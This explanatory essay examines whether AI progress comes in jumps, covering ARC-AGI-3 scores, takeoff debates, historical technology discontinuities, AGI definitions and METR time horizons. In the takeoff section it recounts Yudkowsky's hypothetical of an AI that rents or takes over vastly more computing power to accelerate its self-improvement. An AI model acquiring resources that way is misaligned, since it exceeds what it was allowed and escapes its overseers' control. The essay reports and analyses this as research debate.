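The most dramatic recent rise in scores has been on the foundation's own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games played on a grid of coloured cells. The games come without instructions or a stated goal, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but the strongest models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

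The table shows selected scores on games that the foundation keeps private. The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the November scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The others come from the foundation's paper and ARC Prize's published results.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | no score |
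| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | no score |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no score |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no score |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Reporting a rise from 0.5% to 100% in eight months would mix results from two different tests. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how long it could reason, but its adapted score never fell below 96.7%. The like-for-like rise is from 0.5% to 70.3%, or to 81.2% using Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the standard setup in Faisal's account.

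OpenAI had already shown that a score can jump with no change to the model. In July it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public practice games with these two memory settings switched on, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. News coverage, including The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compared the 38.3% with the model's official 7.8%, which came from the harder private games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, said that such general-purpose settings were fair but that software built around the benchmark was not. Zeng, Wang and colleagues used software built around the benchmark in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and got about 99% on the practice games from models that Anthropic had already released by July. Much of the necessary ability was therefore present while official scores were still low, although people had supplied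 part of the strategy.

The scoring rule hid progress too. If a typical good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²

up to a small bonus for beating the human. An unfinished level scores zero, and the test stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions. In a five-level game, the last level also counts for five times as much as the first. Suppose a model finishes only the first level of every game and takes four times as many actions as a person. Its total is 1/15 of 1/16, or about 0.4%, which is roughly what the best models scored in March. If it finished every level at that pace it would get 6%, at twice the human number of actions 25%, and at the human number 100%.

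Replays confirm that models with near-zero scores had some of the understanding needed to play. In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth it had seen another action pour or dip paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of the same game with its reasoning preserved, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the official leaderboard at the time, no leading model had got past the first level.

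Scoring cannot explain everything, however. If models had improved only by wasting fewer moves, they should have gone through a period of finishing most levels inefficiently. ARC Prize expected this but found a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. So the ability to play each game may appear almost all at once. ARC Prize tests leading models on 55 of its 110 private games. If a model came to understand these one after another, its overall score would climb in many small jumps, much as the separate skills in a language model add up to a smooth loss curve.

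ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. The standard score doubled in six weeks, but the July scores of 7.8% and 30.2% lie between the spring's failures and September's success, and three of the four big steps in the table compare models from different companies. Release dates also don't show how much compute or targeted practice went into each model, whereas the 2022 graphs had compute on the horizontal axis.

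Comparing models by their scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark of static puzzles, partly avoids the problem with dates. In ARC Prize's results from July to November, no model that scored below 82% on ARC-AGI-2 got more than about 10% on ARC-AGI-3, while models above 82% got between 8% and 100%. That looks like a threshold, and ARC-AGI-3 may well require the abilities that ARC-AGI-2 measures. But the ARC-AGI-3 scores include both standard and adapted results, which could account for much of the spread among the models above 82%.

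Papers also disagree about what was holding the models back. *ARC-AGI-3* says that seeing the grid was not the obstacle, because in one game Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% once researchers gave it purpose-built software. The same software left it at 0% in another game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. If either perception or planning were the only thing missing, supplying it could produce a real jump. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model on one graphics processor. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive.

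On this evidence, the models improved very quickly, but the benchmark made the improvement look more abrupt than it was. OpenAI could find out whether one training run contained a sudden change by testing saved copies of GPT-6 Astra from successive stages of its training, keeping the setup fixed and recording the number of levels finished as well as the official score.

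## Whether AI progress as a whole comes in jumps

AI as a whole can improve smoothly even if single abilities appear abruptly, as long as they appear at different times. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single step that puts progress many years ahead of its previous trend. For the whole field to jump, many abilities would have to arrive together, or one would have to matter far more than the rest. People who expect a jump usually think general intelligence is such an ability.

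### The case for a jump

People who expect jumps draw their main evidence from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, and their lines separated only a few million years ago, but only humans do science. Yudkowsky argues in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that this gap "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". If so, a few final changes might turn a mediocre AI system into an extraordinary one.

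Yudkowsky added caveats that later retellings tend to omit. A few million years is long enough for many adaptations, so the gap might be their sum. The gear also can't have been literally missing, because evolution doesn't build a machine around a part that doesn't exist yet. Anyone who thinks a few last changes made the difference therefore has to say what they were. He suggested the brain's ability to model and control itself, or perhaps greater curiosity. If it was curiosity, he would not expect AI to jump at the same point, since an AI could become effective at an earlier stage than our ancestors did.

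*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which Yudkowsky wrote eight days earlier, explains apparent jumps without relying on one final missing piece. He guessed that modelling other people improved self-modelling, which made language possible, and that language led to politics, which strengthened selection for outwitting rivals. Natural selection worked at a constant rate throughout, but each change made the next possible. Farming similarly produced surpluses, then cities, specialists and writing. Such a cascade can look like a jump in the historical record even though no single step was large.

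He also described how an AI could jump by getting more hardware. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then rents or takes over 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that only makes it improve ten times as fast, the planned improvements will take five years, and later ones will also run on the larger system. He expected another discontinuity when AI became able to do AI theory as human researchers do.

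*Foom & Doom 1* revives the missing-piece argument for the age of language models. It predicts that a future type of AI will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, and that the takeoff would be sharp even without recursive self-improvement. It accepts that language models developed very differently. Because the argument is about a different type of AI, smooth progress in language models is weak evidence against it, but the argument is also hard to test before that type appears.

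### The case for continuity

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated these ideas with Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky argued that most innovations do not change the process that produces them. The person who invented Bayes's theorem, for example, could not rewrite their own brain to follow it. If an AI could redesign itself, each improvement would change the system that designs the next one, so he thought past economic growth was a poor guide to what such an AI would do.

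Hanson replied that if changes to the process of innovation matter most, the largest accelerations in history should coincide with them. He estimated that the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar amounts, while Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the arrival of humans should have had a far larger effect than the other two. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He also doubted that being able to change oneself means knowing how to do it usefully.

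Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks. Hanson then asked why anyone should fear that a future change of this kind would cause a speed-up if earlier ones had no relation to past speed-ups. Five months later, Yudkowsky explained that he was talking about how fast knowledge improves, and that population and output are poor measures of this. If wolves become better hunters but need more food, for example, the land may support fewer of them. Hanson's question is still a serious challenge, because the theory loses much of its historical support once it stops predicting when growth accelerates. But three transitions whose causes historians still dispute are not strong evidence against it.

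Hanson's more general argument is about lumpiness, his term for how much of progress comes in large pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by a group that researches the future of AI, he pointed out that the most cited academic papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the pattern is much the same in every field. The best locomotives also improved mainly in small steps. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He would have changed his mind if the architecture of human brains differed in important ways from that of other primates' brains.

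In the same interview, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, which looks far too slow given the progress since. But misjudging how far AI had to go and how fast it would get there doesn't show that the steps were large. Open Philanthropy (2016) records him as finding a massive rise in growth rates plausible, but very unlikely to come from a single superintelligent AI. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than one percent. His scenario requires a vastly faster method of self-improvement that works across many tasks, and an AI that acts as an agent and whose goals change radically along the way. A jump in capability alone would need fewer of these assumptions, so his figure is not an estimate of its probability.

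Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different case for continuity in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world. The full version would therefore arrive in a world its predecessors had already changed. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception in history.

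He thought the comparison with apes was the best argument on the other side, but still a weak one. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for making scientific progress, so their failure to make any is little evidence of what a chimpanzee-level mind could do if someone had designed it to be useful. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing selection pressures argument and says it has received too little scrutiny for such an influential idea. The argument should hold best for abilities that developers can measure and train, such as programming. An ability that nobody tests for could still stay hidden or undeveloped until something else made it useful.

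### Continuous progress can still be very fast

Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with a jump. Takeoff is slow by his definition, quoted by AI Impacts, if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

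Suppose annual growth is 10%, 20%, 35%, 60% and then 100%. Output grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.35 × 1.60, or about 2.9, in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so this counts as slow takeoff. If growth is instead 3% for three years, then 10%, then 100%, output rises by only about 20% before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff is fast. Even the slow path goes from near-ordinary growth to a one-year doubling within five years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reserved "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, would have called that pace moderate. Christiano considered an intelligence explosion very likely.

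The test uses a quantity that people already measure and care about. But nobody can apply it until output has doubled in either four years or one, and by then the warning may be of little use. Output also depends on factories, regulation and how quickly firms adopt AI, so a system could become dangerous before anything unusual appeared in economic statistics.

### How often technologies have jumped

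AI Impacts collected historical cases to find out how common jumps are. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking friends, posting questions online, offering a bounty and searching the web for abrupt-looking graphs. They picked cases that seemed likely to contain jumps and had usable data, so their counts are more like an upper limit for technology in general than an average.

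They measured each jump in years of past progress:

D = (new value − old value) / r − t

Here r is the previous rate of progress per year and t is the number of years since the last data point. If a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Five years have passed, so D is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the measure. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged it a clear departure from the past trend, since a point may lie far above a noisy or sparse trend without being surprising.

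AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump of ten years or more. Ten events caused robust jumps of over a century. The table lists these ten events, with the possible reasons Grace discussed in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020).

| Event | What jumped | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
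| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Start of a century of rapid pyramid building |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | The ambition of its engineer, Brunel |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | A cable replaced ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | The first cable had failed after about a month |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Aircraft at last had the range |
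| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | A new theory of bridge design |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude | Germany wanted range for psychological effect |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | A new source of energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Rockets at last had the range |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | A new class of materials |

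The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 was already about as fast as the record-holding ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft kept getting faster, but they couldn't set an Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The record speed then rose about fourfold at once. An AI that gets steadily better at each step of a research project but can't yet finish the project could be in a similar position. Grace notes that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump.

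Most jumps occurred in product features that were not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per weight, but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness. Neither of the study's two AI trends had a jump of ten years' progress. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, an important 2012 image-recognition network, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

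The size of a jump also depends on which curve a researcher extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes grew exponentially. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison fitted a hyperbola better, and that curve reaches infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. That trend didn't continue, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

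Jumps were more common than Grace had expected. A trend had roughly a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any year, but such jumps made up about 14% of all progress in the average trend. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year after 1987, up from 0.41 before. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

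### Eleven arguments about general AI

General AI could still be an exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers eleven arguments that general AI would cause a jump in progress or follow one.

| Argument for a jump | Main reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans far outperform closely related apes | Evolution wasn't selecting for what humans excel at | Weak |
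| Slightly bigger brains are much more capable | Developers would already be using huge amounts of hardware | Weak |
| AI improves AI in a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate | Not convincing, but good models could make it strong |
| Intelligence is one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things without a jump | Weak |
| One system quickly becomes millions of copies | The copies replace slightly worse software | Rests on a confusion |
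| Finding and training a system takes far more computing than running it | The same reply as for copies | Weak, though a better version may exist |
| The first general AI starts at a high level | Broader measures would already have shown progress | Unlikely |
| AlphaZero learned several games with one system | One case would show little about AI in general | Not investigated |
| A system that matches people at everything exceeds them at some things | People can use machines for those things earlier | Countered |
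| Value leaps when a technology passes a threshold | Developers spend more to reach it, which uses up the gain | Weak |
| Overtaking humans is itself a threshold | Human skill varies, and so does the gap on each task | Weak |

Recent evidence supports the reply about hardware. AI companies now buy chips as fast as they can. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the price of computing rose 30% in four months in early 2026, although it normally falls by about 30% a year. There would be little spare capacity for a new system to use cheaply. This doesn't rule out a jump caused by a much better algorithm running on chips that companies already own.

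Other conclusions look less secure. AI Impacts relied heavily on the rarity of jumps, but when it wrote the list it had verified only about five that were equivalent to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Much later, its study reached ten equivalent to more than a century. Its reply on thresholds also assumes that developers can foresee the threshold and spend accordingly. But by the time physicists understood that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth building them on a huge scale. AI Impacts notes that the feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look much like one if growth sped up enough.

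### The break of 2024 and the jump of spring 2026

The AI trends of the last few years contain two apparent breaks. A trend can break by jumping to a higher level and then continuing at its old pace, which brings future progress forward once. It can also become steeper, so that each later year brings more progress than a year did before the break, and the lead over the old trend keeps growing.

The research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into a single capability index. According to Todd, Epoch thinks that the index began rising faster in early 2024, when many people were saying that training on more text had stopped producing gains. He adds that progress on the time horizon also sped up after 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The evaluation group METR measures it mainly on software tasks.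 The break in Epoch's index is a change of slope, and two years of later models support it much better than any single release could.

The other break rests on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic scored both on its own version of Epoch's index, then fitted a line to its earlier models and let the slope change at Opus 4.6. The slope rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times as steep. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* multiplies 4.28 by two months to get about 8.6 months of normal progress.

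Reading the scores off Anthropic's graph gives a smaller figure. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gap is about six months of progress. One possible reason for the difference is that a fitted line needn't pass through the score for Opus 4.6. The choice of breakpoint matters even more. When Anthropic let the slope change one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the estimated speed-up fell from 4.28 times to 1.86 times.

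Mythos Preview was four to seven months ahead of trend by AI Impacts' formula, which subtracts the time that has passed. The historical study counted only jumps of at least ten years, which on Anthropic's index would require a rise of about 160 points in a single step. AI was already improving so fast that even a striking advance was only months ahead of the old trend.

One model also isn't enough to tell whether scores jumped once or started rising faster. The table projects both cases from the scores on the graph, using the old pace of 15.7 points a year for a one-time jump and 48 points a year, the rate implied by eight points in two months, for a faster rise.

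| | Old trend | Jump in level | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 156 | 161 | 161 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 169 | 185 |
| April 2027 | 171 | 177 | 209 |

Mythos Preview fits the last two columns equally well. Only results from later models can show which column is right, and Anthropic said at the time that it did not know whether the trend would continue. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, so Anthropic hadn't raised all its models to a new level. But Opus 4.7 was not a successor to Mythos Preview, so its result doesn't show how the next top model would perform.

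A larger training run would explain both results. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. Leaks also placed it in a new tier above the Opus models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train it. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend in training compute, so the run may have been unusually large only for Anthropic. If so, Anthropic had made a big increase in size that it couldn't repeat every two months.

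The choice of benchmarks may have enlarged the jump. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics had more influence on Epoch's scores for the strongest models. When the writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, Mythos Preview came out close to the industry's trend. The conversion had problems, including a score for an older model that didn't match the public one. A reader of Todd's article added that Naam's comparison used the same Anthropic data and mainly added models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic may therefore have improved sharply on its own earlier models while catching up with other companies.

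A lasting change of pace would need a cause that continues to operate. AI models might have learned general planning and error correction, which would help with tasks of any length. They might also have made Anthropic's researchers much faster, but the estimated gains seem too small. The median staff estimate was that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, and people often overestimate such gains. Greenblatt estimated that even Mythos Preview increased productivity only about 1.6 times. Todd estimated that this would speed up overall progress about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing power, whereas the jump would have required a factor of three or four. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret.

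*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also calculates what would follow if the faster pace lasted, though it calls this unlikely. It converts the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview and assumes that the horizon then doubles every month. By the end of 2026, models would complete tasks that take a person about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. In November, METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, on newer and harder tasks. The harder tasks and stronger unreleased models are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundred times. A one-off gain, mostly from a larger model, fits the evidence on Mythos Preview better than a new pace of one doubling a month, although a smaller lasting acceleration could still be hidden in the noise.

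## From isolated feats to reliable general ability

A model can set a record on a capability index and still fail at ordinary office work, so a rising index does not show that AI has moved from impressive feats to reliable generality. Some people expect that move to be abrupt because they think a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. They have an argument for this that does not rely on benchmarks or on the gap between apes and humans.

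### Whether generality has a threshold

The physicist David Deutsch set out the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), calling it "the jump to universality". Roman numerals need ever more symbols as numbers get larger. With ten digits whose value depends on their position, people can write any whole number. This small change in the rules removes the limit altogether. Deutsch finds the same pattern in alphabets, which can spell words that nobody has coined yet, and in computers, which can run any program once they have the right few basic instructions. He thinks people are universal too, because they can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. On this view, a mind that falls just short of universality is much less able than a person, because there are whole kinds of problem it can never solve.

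Some writers on AI forums make a similar claim about problem-solving. They say a general intelligence can devise new methods for any kind of problem, test them and adopt the ones that work. A system that lacks part of this ability can use only the methods it learned in training.

The comparison with computers is weaker than it looks, because universality in principle is easy to achieve. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that one of Google's language models could carry out every step of a universal computer once he connected it to an external memory. So AI had passed that threshold while models still made mistakes in long sums. A universal machine can also be so slow that it never finishes anything useful. People care about what a system can do with limited time, memory and practice, all of which come in degrees.

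One forum writer predicted that a system without general intelligence would play worse than an average human beginner if given the rules of an unfamiliar board game about as complex as chess. He accepted that his view would be wrong if a system passed this test and no intelligence explosion followed. ARC-AGI-3 is a similar test, and in some ways a harder one because players have to discover the rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered it in the adapted setup in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This counts against the idea that learning new games leads quickly to an explosion. But the ARC games are small, and the writer had reserved the right to reject a game as too similar to known ones.

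Another part of Deutsch's account transfers better to AI. He argues that universality requires error correction, because otherwise mistakes build up and limit how long a computation can run. Suppose an AI agent notices its mistakes on a long project, but each correction introduces r new mistakes on average. If r is below 1, clearing up one original mistake takes an average of 1/(1 − r) corrections, by the same formula as for the atomic pile. If r is 1 or more, the project tends to get worse the longer the agent works on it.

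This is a real threshold, and an agent could cross it through small improvements. It would do so in some fields before others. Software tests expose most bad corrections within seconds, while a flaw in a business plan may go unnoticed for a year. The agent might therefore sustain very long programming projects well before it could do the same in management.

### Uneven ability

The opposing view is that general intelligence has no threshold because it is not a single quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goal in more kinds of environment. There are a great many kinds of both, with no neutral way to list or weight them, so equally reasonable ways of combining test results into an overall score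 can rank the same systems differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange" intelligence because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways people are not used to. Image classifiers, for example, recognise objects under a huge range of conditions, but researchers can fool them with changes too small for people to see. They compare these failures to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to become very capable without ever passing through a stage at which its abilities resemble a person's. If they are right, people waiting for a recognisably human-level machine may miss more important changes.

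The argument about weights is convincing, but it does not settle whether abilities develop together. A hundred separate abilities could still improve together if they shared a cause, such as larger training runs. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the differences between language models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. However, those benchmarks all used text, and models can do well on one problem and badly on a similar one. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, which is much less true of AI.

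Larger differences appear outside text. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Such gaps need not be permanent. METR found similar exponential growth in several domains, starting from different levels. In November 2026, it reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for mostly software tasks. If two domains double at that pace, a gap of 40 to 100 times amounts to a delay of 19 to 24 months. Reliable generality would then arrive over a few years, one domain after another. Some domains may improve more slowly, especially those where answers are hard to check quickly, and the delay there would keep growing.

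### Two attempts to draw a line

Companies and governments still want a definition they can apply. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Levels of AGI* (2023). It separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do. They call a system general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
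|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system reaches a level when it performs that well on most tasks, but the paper left the choice of tasks to later work. That omission matters more now than it did in 2023. In METR's November tests, models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation but did worse at scoring philosophical arguments. They would therefore reach a higher level if the list were mostly programming tasks than if it were mostly judgement calls. The percentiles also do not measure reliability. A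 system might beat the median professional on average while failing one case in fifty in a way that no professional would.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and makes each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
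|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for long-term memory are more informative than the totals. GPT-5, like GPT-4, forgot everything between sessions unless something outside the model kept a record. The paper warns that a system with a total of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia, and that developers can hide this weakness by giving the model a very long text to read each time. The two memory settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 practice games show how much such workarounds can help.

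Weighting the ten scores equally and adding them up are both conventions. If the scores were multiplied instead, on the reasoning that a mind is only as good as its weakest part, GPT-5 would get zero and be no closer to AGI than GPT-4. Neither method is wrong, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict.

The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics in 2025. A year later, another OpenAI model was producing hundreds of papers of new mathematics, but it could not have scored higher than GPT-5 in that subject.

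Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. If so, the 50th percentile, a score of 100 and a success rate of 50% are all conventional thresholds. They are still useful if people fix them in advance and report the full profile, but the date a model crosses one has no special significance for how AI works.

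### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons have a more familiar unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It averages the times of the successful attempts, and uses an estimate if it has no reliable timings. Then it runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

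P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, P is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by the time a person needs, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

The 50% level is convenient because it falls in the middle of the data. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Even if an agent never fails, it takes about 300 attempts to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a hundred.

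| When measured or released | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours |
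| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

METR changed its tasks over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable. By early 2026 the old tasks had become too easy to give precise results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The last row uses the longer and harder tasks that METR introduced in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That paper puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR's original estimate, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), was seven months.

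The doubling time of METR’s time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

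It is also unclear whether every doubling is an equal step. A robot that can assemble ten bookshelves can presumably assemble twenty, as *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out, but the essay suggests that longer projects are harder because they need higher-level skills, such as planning a program's architecture. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

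### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would keep a worker who failed half of their assignments. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called a 50% success rate "a low bar" and noted the lack of data at 95% or 99%. A simple model gives an idea of what the results at those rates might be.

In 2025 Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If H is that half-life, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

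P(t) = 2^(−t/H)

To find the longest task an agent can finish with probability p, set P equal to p and solve for t:

t = H × ln(1/p) / ln 2

The formula gives 0.32 times the half-life for 80% success and 0.0145 times the half-life for 99%. The table applies it to METR's 27 hours.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
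| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 95% | 0.074 | 2 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23 minutes |

So an agent with an even chance of finishing more than three days' work would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of under half an hour. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, tasks that agents now finish half the time would reach 80% success in about six months and 99% in about 22. A delay of a year or two is long for AI, but far from permanent.

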